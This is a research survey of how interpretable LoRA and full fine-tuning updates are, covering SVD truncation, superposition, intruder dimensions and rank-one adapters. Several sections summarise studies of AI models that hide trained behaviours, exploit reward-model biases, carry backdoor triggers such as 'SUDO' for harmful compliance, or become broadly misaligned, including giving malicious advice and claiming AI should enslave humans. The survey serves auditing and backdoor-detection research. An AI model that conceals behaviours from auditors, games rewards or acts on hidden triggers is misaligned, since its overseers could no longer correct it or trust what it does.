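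The developers also suggest a geometric explanation. The adapters trained on transcripts tended to have higher stable ranks, which might mean that behaviour and concealment are less cleanly separated in them. The two-concept example counts against this, because overlapping concepts give a lower stable rank than the same concepts at right angles. The amount of training may be a simpler explanation. With one pass over the data in batches of eight, 40,000 documents take 5,000 steps and 6,000 transcripts take 750. The longer training may have made the behaviour adapter much larger than the concealment adapter. The strongest part of their sum would then mostly reflect the behaviour, whether or not the two adapters overlapped.

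None of this explains why truncation makes the document-trained models confess. It must weaken the concealment more than the model's knowledge of itself, but that could be because concealment is more fragile. If a model needs most of its update to keep a secret under varied questioning, any large cut might break the concealment, whichever parts it removed. Two controls would help settle this: keeping a different singular part instead of the first, and keeping all the parts but scaling them down to the total strength of the truncated update.

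High success rates do not require access to the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also introduces adversarial decoding, which exaggerates the differences between the next-word predictions of the fine-tuned model and those of a reference model. It performed as well as truncation. Sheshadri and colleagues had already reached 87% and 83% on the two groups of document-trained models by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than GPT-5, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But several quite different methods seem to uncover what these models hide, so success on them is weak evidence for any particular account of their geometry.

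### An adapter with 52 biases

AuditBench may also favour truncation because each of its models has exactly one hidden behaviour. The developers therefore tried an adapter that makes a model exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed bias was towards numbers written with a decimal place, even in "Do 15.0 push-ups".

| Parts kept per matrix | Biases identified in ten guesses | Did the investigator mention reward models? |
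|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

The investigator learned nothing useful from the strongest parts alone. This adapter had much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench, and the developers say the result is consistent with many behaviours being spread over many parts. They call the experiment brief and ask readers to treat it with scepticism. The counts are too small to show much about how the biases are arranged, but they don't suggest that each part holds one bias. When the investigator used three parts instead of two, it found no further biases, but it did find the theme that all 52 share.

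### Strength is not importance

Truncation also relies on the assumption that the strongest parts matter most. The singular value σₖ is the length of what part k adds for an input of length one pointing exactly along vₖ. On real text, the average squared length of what it adds is

σₖ² × (average of (vₖ·x)²),

so a strong part contributes little if inputs rarely point in its direction. A part with σ = 4 and a typical dot product of 0.1 adds about 0.4, whereas a part with σ = 1 and a typical dot product of 2 adds about 2. Later layers may then amplify one addition and ignore another, and the SVD of a single matrix takes no account of either effect.

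*LoRA-Lens* measured capacity utilisation, the fraction of an adapter's rank that carries a meaningful share of its strength. In five models from three families, training reduced it from 1.0 to between 0.43 and 0.83. Adapters on value matrices became two to three times more compressed than those on query matrices, which might mean that value adapters could use a lower rank.

The value adapters were more important than the query adapters. The researchers measured Fisher sensitivity, which estimates how much a model's predictions change when one of its parameters changes slightly. In the three models they examined this way, the B factors of the value adapters were about 30 to 350 times more sensitive than those of the query adapters. A likely reason is that value matrices supply the content that attention passes into the residual stream, while query matrices only affect which tokens it comes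 from. Lowering the rank of the query adapters was safe in the models they tested, but lowering the rank of the value adapters could do harm. Preserving the value adapters and shrinking the query adapters saved 38% of the parameters, with a worst-case loss of 0.006 across the five models. Choosing ranks from the singular values instead gave a worst-case loss of 0.067.

These results show that when a few singular values dominate a matrix, the rest is not necessarily redundant. They compare whole matrices, though, so they do not prove that an important concept sits in the weak parts of any one matrix. *LoRAForge* (2026) also warns, based on 20,332 matrices from 85 adapters, that even when a few parts hold most of the strength, removing the others may harm performance on the task.

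A concept can sit well below the top of the ranking. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, studied a chat model poisoned so that it refused harmful requests unless they contained a secret trigger. They took one singular direction from the change to an attention-output matrix in an early layer and measured how closely the model's activations pointed along it. This cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from both harmful and harmless prompts without it, so the SVD had isolated something very close to the concept "the trigger is present". But the direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so cutting the update to rank one would have deleted it. Zhong and Raghunathan conclude that the top singular vectors correspond to newly learned behaviours, but they count the first 20 in each of two matrices per layer as "top". An inspector who did not know the trigger would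 still have to work out which of those 40 directions per layer mattered.

The clearest evidence that ranking by singular value can separate two things a model has learned comes from full fine-tuning, which leaves weight matrices with a very different singular structure from LoRA's, according to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fully fine-tuned three models on classification tasks where a misleading shortcut often gives the right answer. In a dataset of online comments, for example, comments that mention certain social groups are more often labelled toxic. Keeping only the largest 5–20% of the singular values reduced the models' reliance on the shortcut by 23–68% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the comment data, keeping the smallest singular values or a random selection worked less well.

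Sun and Troitskii then trained LoRA adapters on the comment data at ranks from 16 to 256. At every rank, the adapters relied on the shortcut about as much as the fully fine-tuned model did. Sun and Troitskii suggest that unrestricted training can leave weak regularities in the small singular values, whereas LoRA has to fit the task and the shortcut into the same few directions, but they have not examined those directions to check. They also compared adapters trained at different ranks instead of reducing the rank of a finished one, so removing the weakest parts of a trained adapter might still remove some of the shortcut.

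## Why does training mix several concepts in one update, and is full fine-tuning different?

A better way of splitting ΔW helps only if the update has separable parts. Four things can entangle the concepts in an adapter, and each has a different remedy:

- Rotation: the training loss depends only on the sum of the components, so training may leave each concept mixed across several of them. A change of basis can undo this.
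- Overlap: the concepts have directions that are not at right angles. To undo this, an inspector needs data on when each concept is active.
- Superposition: the adapter has learned more concepts than it has components. No change of basis can separate them, so the inspector needs a larger dictionary of directions.
- Spread: the behaviour depends on changes in many layers and on the base model's nonlinear computation between them. No single matrix contains it, so the inspector has to trace it through the running model.

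One adapter can have all four problems at once.

### Rotation and overlap

If the adapter has learned at most r concepts in a matrix, and their directions are linearly independent, some change of basis will give each concept its own component. That basis is hard to find because every choice of basis gives the same ΔW.

Overlap makes the search harder. Suppose the model represents Norway by the direction (1, 0) and cooking by (0.6, 0.8). A text with Norway at strength n and cooking at strength c then gives the input

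x = n(1, 0) + c(0.6, 0.8).

A component that reads along (1, 0), the Norway direction, has an adapter activation of n + 0.6c, so it also responds to recipes. To respond to Norway alone, it would have to read along (1, −0.75), which gives n + c(0.6 − 0.6) = n. The best direction for detecting a concept therefore depends on the other concepts the model represents in nearby directions.

Real text can provide the information missing from ΔW. If most texts are about Norway or cooking but not both, the inputs lie mostly along two lines, and the directions of those lines determine both read directions. If every text about Norway is also about cooking in the same proportion, the inputs lie along one line and these texts can't separate the concepts.

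Overlap also causes problems when people combine adapters. If someone merges two of them into the same matrix, the output for an input x is W₀x + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x. The second adapter interferes with the first one's task unless ΔW₂x is zero or harmless on that task's inputs.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* describes training RoBERTa, a small language model, on six classification tasks in sequence. After each task, the researchers merged the LoRA adapter into the model and started a new one. They then measured the model's performance on every task, retraining only its final classification layer each time. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but with further training, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Overlap between the tasks' directions fits this result better than a shortage of components, which is unlikely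 because the sum of six rank-r updates can have rank 6r. However, each adapter also changes the inputs of later layers, so some of the damage may come from effects spreading through the model.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Now suppose a rank-two adapter has learned three concepts, with directions at 120 degrees to each other:

- Norway: (1, 0)
- Cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Football: (−0.5, −0.87)

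The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5 (for cooking and football, 0.25 − 0.75). A text purely about Norway, at strength 1, therefore gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 along the three directions. The two negative readings are interference, a side effect of fitting three concepts into a plane.

No change of basis can give each concept its own component. In a plane, a read direction gives zero only for inputs on the line perpendicular to it. The three concepts lie on three different lines, so any read direction responds to at least two of them. The three directions also add up to zero, so a text with all three topics at equal strength gives the same input as a text with none of them.

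Describing this adapter requires three directions and the assumption that few concepts are active at once. Sparse autoencoders describe activations this way, and a similar approach exists for weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats the true mechanisms of a small network of this kind as rank-one matrices, one for each feature. A rank-two matrix can therefore have three meaningful rank-one parts, even though its SVD has only two.

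Interference also makes weights misleading. Someone who found the −0.5 between Norway and cooking might wrongly conclude that the model has learned to suppress cooking when a text mentions Norway. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such weights a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than how it handles one example.

### Why superposition needs a nonlinearity

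A plain adapter is linear, and a linear network gains little from superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes networks trained to compress many features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. In one set, the networks had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. Other networks applied a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to their outputs. They behaved like the linear network when most features were active at once, but stored extra features in overlapping directions when each feature was rarely active.

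The three-concept example shows why. Suppose exactly one concept is active, at strength 1, and compare the squared errors of the reconstruction:

| Arrangement | Output for Norway alone | Average error over the three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts at right angles, third dropped | (1, 0, 0) | 0.33 |
| Three at 120 degrees, linear | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.50 |
| Three at 120 degrees, linear, scaled by 2/3 | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | 0.33 |
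| Three at 120 degrees, with ReLU | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

The linear network with three overlapping concepts can at best match the one that drops a concept. The ReLU removes the interference, so the third concept adds no error. *Alternative Models of Superposition* also explains that the ReLU filters out negative interference, which a linear network cannot eliminate.

The filter works only while concepts rarely occur together. If Norway has strength 1 and cooking 0.4, the readings are 0.8 for Norway, −0.1 for cooking and −0.7 for football, so the ReLU sets both cooking and football to zero, even though cooking is present. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which analyses the same kind of network with equally important features, notes that features can stay at right angles until they outnumber the dimensions, and must overlap after that.

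A LoRA adapter has no nonlinearity between A and B, but the surrounding model does. Suppose a rank-two adapter on an MLP's gate matrix sends the three readings to three neurons. If the frozen weights contribute nothing there and the MLP uses a ReLU, the neurons output (1, 0, 0). The adapter and the frozen neurons then form exactly the network in the last row of the table. Many current models use smoother functions that shrink negative values without removing them all, so the filtering would be less clean. Later layers may similarly filter the output of adapters that write into the residual stream. Superposition can therefore occur in an adapter even though the adapter is linear, but the toy networks were trained on synthetic data, so we can't tell from them how often it occurs in real adapters.

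### How much an adapter can store

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of adapters directly by training them to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704 bits, and knowledge of language doesn't help to predict it. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 404. Tan and colleagues added up the stored bits and increased the number of sequences until the total stopped growing.

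On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. These are lower bounds because the totals were still rising slowly when training ended.

The results for a larger model are more directly relevant to superposition. A rank-one adapter on all seven matrices in each of the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B has 168 components. It stored 93% of the information in 1,600 random sequences, almost ten per component. If each component had served only one sequence, the adapter could have stored at most 168, so many components must have served several. This shows that an adapter can hold far more unrelated items than it has components, although a memorised sequence is not a concept in the usual sense and the measurement doesn't show how the adapter arranged the sequences.

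Ordinary fine-tuning may use little of this capacity. Tan and colleagues also trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million numbers on 2,000 three-digit additions. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, the adapter held only about 193 bits specific to those examples, not counting whatever it learned about addition in general. An adapter for a narrow task may therefore have enough components for its concepts. If so, rotation and overlap are more likely causes of entanglement within a matrix than a shortage of components.

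How much an adapter stores also depends on which matrices it modifies. On the small model, an adapter on the MLP matrices stored 3.06 bits per number, while one of about the same size on the attention matrices stored 2.03. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 2.27 and 0.53, although the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate.

Tan and colleagues then replaced the pretrained base model with a randomly initialised one. At first, the adapter stored just 0.71 bits per number, because the random model's outputs were too small to make any token likely. When training could also adjust a single number that scales the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained model with the same change. At least for memorising random tokens, an adapter can work well without any meaningful features in the base model. An inspector therefore can't assume that every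 direction an adapter uses corresponds to something the base model already represents.

### Behaviours spread over many layers

Even if every matrix had separate components, the model's behaviour might depend on how those components interact. Suppose two adapters in different layers each add 1 to a signal that is otherwise 0, and a later neuron passes on only the part of the signal above 1. The neuron outputs 1 with both adapters and 0 if either is removed, so each adapter seems responsible for the whole effect. If the neuron instead capped the signal at 1, removing either adapter would change nothing, and both would seem irrelevant. Splitting the two matrices differently can't resolve this, because the interaction happens in a neuron of the frozen model.

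In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to trace backdoors they had trained into two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, using rank-16 LoRA adapters. They tested three kinds of backdoor. In a news classification task, a trigger sentence changed the label "World" to "Sports". The phrase "Current year: 2024" produced a fixed refusal, and the word "SUDO" made the model comply with harmful requests.

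A simple classifier could tell from the activations whether a prompt contained the trigger, with 90–100% accuracy from the first layer onwards. Yu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that carried the backdoor. Heads are units that work in parallel within an attention block, each adding its own output to the residual stream. The search had three steps:

1. Average each head's output at the last token over prompts that contain the trigger.
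2. Run the model on prompts without the trigger, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much more likely the backdoor answer becomes.
3. Rank the heads by this effect, then remove the top ones while the model processes prompts with the trigger.

They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads to form a steering vector and subtracted it from the residual stream at one layer. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked. The last column is for the layer with the lowest percentage.

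| Model | Backdoor | Unchanged | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Changed label | 100 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Changed label | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

The 32 heads are about 3% of the total. The paper's abstract and the abstract of a later version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, report a reduction of over 90% from removing them, but only two of the six cases reach that figure. Removing one to eight heads often made little difference. For the fixed refusal in Qwen-2.5, removing 32 heads worked less well than removing 16. The same method, applied to adapters of the same rank, found a small set of heads for some backdoors but not for others.

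The fixed refusal is harder to remove than the table suggests. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, an independent reproduction, points out that the usual measure counts only one exact sentence. With 32 heads removed, Llama-2 gave that sentence on 65% of new triggered prompts but still refused about 99% of them, often starting with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Subtracting the vector helped, but less than it had seemed to. Llama-2 then gave good answers to 30% of triggered prompts and 66% of prompts without the trigger, while Qwen-2.5 did so for 21% and 74%. Removing heads also made both models worse on untriggered prompts.

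These results suggest that some backdoors depend on more of the model than a few heads. The search could also have missed parts of the backdoor, since it ranked only attention heads, and only by their output at the last token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes another distributed backdoor, in which a three-word Latin trigger makes a model with 8 billion parameters switch from English to French. Many heads in the early layers gather information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last position, and the middle layers carry the signal onwards.

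Neither study shows how functions are distributed among the adapter's own components. Removing a head removes the frozen weights' contribution along with the adapter's, so the evidence is relevant to spread but provides little information about rotation, overlap or superposition within a matrix.

### What changes with full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning produces a single matrix ΔW for each weight matrix, with no stored factors whose arbitrary components could be mistaken for meaningful ones. But an inspector still has to choose how to split ΔW. A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have 4,096 singular parts, compared with at most 16 for a rank-16 adapter, and it holds 128 times as many trained numbers.

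*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compares the finished weight matrices, W₀ + ΔW, that the two methods produce. The researchers computed the SVD of each finished matrix and of the original W₀, then examined the ten strongest singular vectors of the finished matrix. They called a vector an intruder dimension if its highest cosine similarity to any singular vector of W₀ fell below a threshold. They studied RoBERTa on six classification tasks and versions of the language model LLaMA trained on code, mathematics or instructions.

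LoRA produced many intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with thresholds of about 0.6 to 0.9. In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter for mathematics had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. In most runs, the researchers set the scaling constant α to twice the rank. When they held it at 8 instead, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank.

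An intruder dimension looks like an ideal place to find what an adapter has learned, since it is both new and strong. To test its role, the researchers changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Here λ = 1 changes nothing and λ = 0 removes the intruder. For one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 lowered accuracy by only 0.1% but undid a third of the forgetting (the damage fine-tuning had done to the model's original abilities). For a RoBERTa model, λ = 0.7 had a similar benefit without lowering accuracy. Weakening original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse. Most of an intruder's strength thus seems to harm the model's other abilities without helping the task, so someone who inspects the strongest new direction first may learn more about side effects than about the skill. In the six-task experiment, LoRA added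 new intruders with each task, and the researchers think this is why it forgot faster.

These vectors come from the SVD of the whole matrix after fine-tuning, not the SVD of ΔW, so each may combine the adapter's changes with the original weights. Finding them doesn't separate the concepts in the update.

The difference between the methods may not come from the rank limit alone. Awofeso and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for RoBERTa on three language tasks, with ranks from 1 up to the full size of the layer. The stable rank of ΔW stayed in a narrow range as the permitted rank grew, even when the adapter could have represented any update full fine-tuning might make. They attribute this to how LoRA trains. The rank-2,048 result for LLaMA2-7B seems to conflict with this, but the choice of α may explain why. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, holding α at 8 gave updates a much lower effective rank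 than raising α in step with the rank.

### Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights

The kind of training can matter as much as the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They also counted methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers as reinforcement learning. Although training could change every weight, 68.5–96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning.

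Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as "the same" if it changed by at most 0.00001. They compared weights stored in a limited-precision format, which near 0.02 can represent only values about 0.00012 apart, so many smaller changes would disappear in rounding. Some weights may therefore have changed too little to register, but this can't explain the gap between the two kinds of training, because they used the same test for both.

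The researchers repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen to check that the changed weights were enough. The new models did at least as well as the originals, and every weight matched to within 0.0001. The choice of weights was also partly repeatable. In runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance.

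The training data seems to be the main reason some updates leave most weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case and 69% in another. Training on pairs of better and worse answers that were unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A model needs little adjustment to produce answers to which it already assigns a high probability.

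A sparse update can still be complex. The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers and matrices, and the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Sparsity and low rank are separate properties. An identity matrix with 4,096 rows has only one nonzero number per row but full rank, while a rank-one matrix can have no zeros at all. Inspecting only the changed weights would mean examining fewer numbers, but the behaviour would still be spread over many layers, and a single weight is no more likely to represent a concept than a single component is.

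Reinforcement learning may still leave fewer unrelated things in an update than supervised fine-tuning does. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secret codes in the training data of rank-4 adapters. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the codes, but GRPO, a method that samples several answers and rewards the correct ones, stored none. The model rarely produced a secret code by chance, so there was almost nothing to reward.

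Individual numbers in an adapter may also matter more under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) describes adapters that keep A fixed and train only a limited number of entries in B. With supervised fine-tuning, choosing the entries at random worked about as well as an informed choice. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, a random choice did not improve on the base model, while a choice based on gradients matched ordinary LoRA. When supervised fine-tuning can learn the same task through many different sets of entries, we can learn little about the task from the particular set it uses.

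### Is the difficulty peculiar to LoRA?

Full fine-tuning has most of the same problems. Overlap and superposition depend largely on how the base model represents its inputs, and spread depends on how its layers work together, so replacing LoRA with full fine-tuning removes none of them. It also gives an inspector far more numbers to search. Of these problems, only the arbitrary split into stored components comes from LoRA's own design, and an inspector can avoid it by working with ΔW. Full fine-tuning does avoid LoRA's strong new directions, which can distract an inspector from the parts that matter for the task.

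LoRA also has an advantage here because its update to each matrix can respond to at most r independent input directions. To compare the methods directly, researchers could train the same known set of concepts with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, then test how well an inspector could recover them. The studies of intruder dimensions, stable rank and changed weights measure the shape of the two methods' updates, so they can't show which method's are easier to interpret.

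## Is an adapter of rank one easier to interpret?

A rank-one adapter has only one component, so its stored factors don't have the ambiguity that comes from mixing components. An inspector can state exactly what the adapter does at its matrix, which is to add one direction to the output in proportion to the input's dot product with another. It is much less clear whether these two directions mean anything recognisable. Most of the evidence comes from models that became broadly harmful after narrow training and from one model that learned to reason at length.

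### One direction and one number per token

At rank one, the correction is

ΔWx = α(a·x)b.

The adapter adds some multiple of the same direction b on every token. The only other factor pairs with the same product are ca and b/c, where c is any nonzero number. For example, take a = (2, 1), b = (1, 3) and α = 1. With c = −2, the pair becomes (−4, −2) and (−0.5, −1.5). On the input (1, 1), the adapter activation is 3 for the original pair and −6 for the new one, but both add (3, 9) to the output.

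ΔW therefore determines the line along which the adapter reads and the line along which it writes. Someone who has only ΔW can find both, because every row of ΔW is a multiple of a and every column is a multiple of b. The SVD gives the same two directions.

The size and sign of the adapter activation remain arbitrary. To compare two components, an inspector should use the length of the vector each adds to the output, not the activation. The inspector can interpret a negative activation only after checking which way b points.

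The directions stay unique when a model has many rank-one adapters, as long as each is on a different matrix. Nine rank-one adapters in nine layers have as many components as one rank-nine adapter in a single layer. An inspector can mix the components within the rank-nine adapter without changing what the model does, but moving part of a component to another layer would change it.

Unique directions can still be hard to interpret. A component that reads along the Norway direction also responds to cooking if the Norway and cooking directions overlap, and a read direction that barely changes during training still mostly reflects the random seed.

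On an attention-output or MLP-down matrix, b acts as a steering vector whose strength the adapter sets separately for each token. The vector a acts like a condition with no threshold, so the adapter adds b to some degree at nearly every token.

### Emergent misalignment from one component

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans.

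Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reduced this to a very small case. They produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-one adapter, and reported that the model switched abruptly from aligned to misaligned behaviour during training. They linked the switch to a rotation of the adapter's vectors. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how to measure the rotation:

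1. Take the vector v at training step t, and the same vector five steps earlier and five steps later.
2. Subtract v from both of the others.
3. Compute the cosine between the two differences.

The cosine is −1 if the vector keeps moving in the same direction and +1 if it reverses. For example, if a vector moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (2, 1), the differences from the middle point are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine is 0, meaning a right-angle turn. A peak in this measure marks a moment when training changed direction.

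Rao and colleagues tested whether such peaks reliably accompany misalignment. They trained the same base model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They used a rank-one adapter in some runs and rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices in others. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had a language model score them.

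In the first phase, the rank-one adapter's vectors turned sharply at about step 200, but the misalignment scores did not change then. In the later phases there were several peaks and troughs, whether the model was learning safe or risky advice. A sharp turn may therefore be a common event in training, with no connection to misalignment. However, Rao and colleagues cite scores from a rank-32 run, which weakens the comparison at step 200. They also studied only one base model.

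In their experiment, training on about 40 safe examples at first seemed to remove the model's misalignment and make it resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, retraining on risky advice made the model misaligned again. A model learns more from fine-tuning data than the behaviour researchers want to study, and a rank-one adapter has to store all of it in one write direction, which makes that direction harder to interpret.

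### What does the write direction contain?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared a learned write direction with a direction for misalignment that they found independently. To find the misalignment direction, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice with 336 rank-32 adapters, then subtracted the model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the ordinary chat model made up to half of its answers misaligned.

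The rank-one adapter causes misalignment, but the cosine between its write direction and the misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04. Two random directions in this model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so the overlap is more than chance would usually produce but still tiny. An inspector who compared the adapter with the known misalignment direction would probably have called it harmless.

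One possible explanation is that b contains a little of the misalignment direction. A cosine of 0.04 means that only 0.16% of b's squared length lies along that direction. When the researchers removed that part from the write direction of an adapter in layer 24, misalignment fell by 30%, so the small overlap has an effect far out of proportion to its size, though most of the misalignment survives without it. When they removed the misalignment direction from the whole residual stream at that layer, misalignment fell by 76%. This larger drop partly reflects the frozen model, because everything along the misalignment direction at that layer that the adapter didn't write comes from the frozen weights processing the text so far.

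The other explanation is that two directions almost at right angles where they enter the residual stream can have fairly similar effects after later layers have processed them. The researchers added each direction to the base model separately and compared the changes in its later activations. The cosine between the changes reached 0.42, well above the figure for random vectors. An inspector therefore has to follow a write direction through the frozen layers to interpret it.

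*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) provides some further evidence that different fine-tunes act through the same parts of the model. The researchers found a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model, then put the output of one fine-tuned attention head at a time into the base model and measured how much it contributed to that direction. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were in the same positions in every fine-tuned model, but a head in the same position could still respond to different things in different models.

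Overlap between features could also explain why a narrow lesson has broad effects. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that strengthening one feature also strengthens others with nearby directions. They used SAEs on five models and found that features tied to training data that causes misalignment were closer to harmful features than features tied to other data were. Removing the training examples nearest to harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random did. On this account, a write direction that encodes exactly one lesson would still strengthen every feature it overlaps with.

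### Nine adapters in nine layers

Soligo and Turner's group also trained a model on bad medical advice with nine rank-one adapters, each on the MLP-down matrix of a different layer. This gave them nine numbers per token, few enough to study individually. They collected aligned and misaligned answers, on medical and other topics, and trained simple classifiers on the nine adapter activations to tell these groups apart. Every classifier was right more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best classifier, which separated aligned from misaligned medical answers, was right 69% of the time.

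These scores are modest, but the classifiers relied on different adapters for different distinctions. The researchers repeated the analysis on only the tokens that mattered most to the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original. Two adapters distinguished medical misalignment from other misalignment, and six others helped separate aligned from misaligned answers outside medicine. Steering the model with subsets of the adapters supported this division into a medical group and a general group.

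This is some of the better evidence that rank-one components can specialise, because it combines what the adapters respond to with what they do. However, it applies to groups of adapters in one model, not to individual adapters. It also shows that the model learned something specific to medicine as well as general misalignment.

Training seems to favour the general solution over the narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can also learn a direction for the narrow behaviour if the training loss includes a KL divergence term, which penalises differences between two sets of predictions. The general solution fitted the data better and was less sensitive to disturbances. A component's label may therefore need to describe a much broader behaviour than anything in its training data.

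### Can a steering vector replace the adapter?

If an adapter's behaviour depended only on its write direction, a fixed steering vector should reproduce that behaviour. Another group tested something close to this by repeating the insecure-code experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with adapters of rank 4 or 32 in one layer at a time. Misalignment was strong with the adapter in layer 21 or 41, moderate in layer 31 and almost absent in layer 51. It was generally stronger at rank 32.

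For each rank-32 adapter, they ran the models with and without it on an unrelated task and recorded how the activations changed at the adapted layer. They kept the changes that were most alike across tokens, averaged them, and added the average to the original model. This produced similar kinds of misaligned answers, including sexist claims and advice to commit crimes. But they had to multiply the averages by 20 to 150, and steered models that were as misaligned as the adapted ones were less coherent.

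The vectors therefore reproduced only part of the effect, possibly because the adapter changes its output from token to token or uses more than one direction. The averaging may also have removed something important, since the group discarded the changes that differed most from the rest. The vectors were no easier to read as words. The vocabulary items closest to the layer-21 vector were "Think" and "sheer", and those closest to the layer-41 vector were an equals sign and a closing bracket.

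### Does a low rank change what the model learns?

Training at rank one to get a simpler adapter may also produce different behaviour than training at a higher rank. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes training on insecure code at ranks 1, 8, 32 and 64. As the rank increased, broad misalignment fell almost to zero, and the models behaved more like a fully fine-tuned model, which learned to write insecure code without much broader harm. The researchers suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to build something specific to insecure code, so it instead strengthens a misaligned persona that the base model already contains and that writes insecure code fairly well.

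*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Misalignment increased with rank from 4 to 128, while the direction in which the model's activations drifted stayed the same. Each setting had only one training run. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. It also concludes that rank can influence a model's alignment.

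Differences in models and training data may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, researchers can't assume that an explanation of a rank-one adapter also holds for a larger adapter trained on the same data. If the persona explanation is right, rank-one adapters could be easier to interpret because they rely on something the base model already represents, and a larger adapter might have learned something else.

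### Reasoning with 448 components

Ward and colleagues used rank-one adapters to study a more useful and complicated skill, reasoning at length before answering. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons this way. The adapters' 448 components, 192 in MLP blocks and 256 in attention blocks, had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model. They compared the adapted model with a fully fine-tuned one on two mathematics tests and one science test.

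| Test | Base model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The exact shares are uncertain because the tests are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the adapted model solved 15 and the fully fine-tuned model 18. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, they differed by two correct answers. Still, the rank-one adapter clearly recovers most of the gain, so its components are worth explaining.

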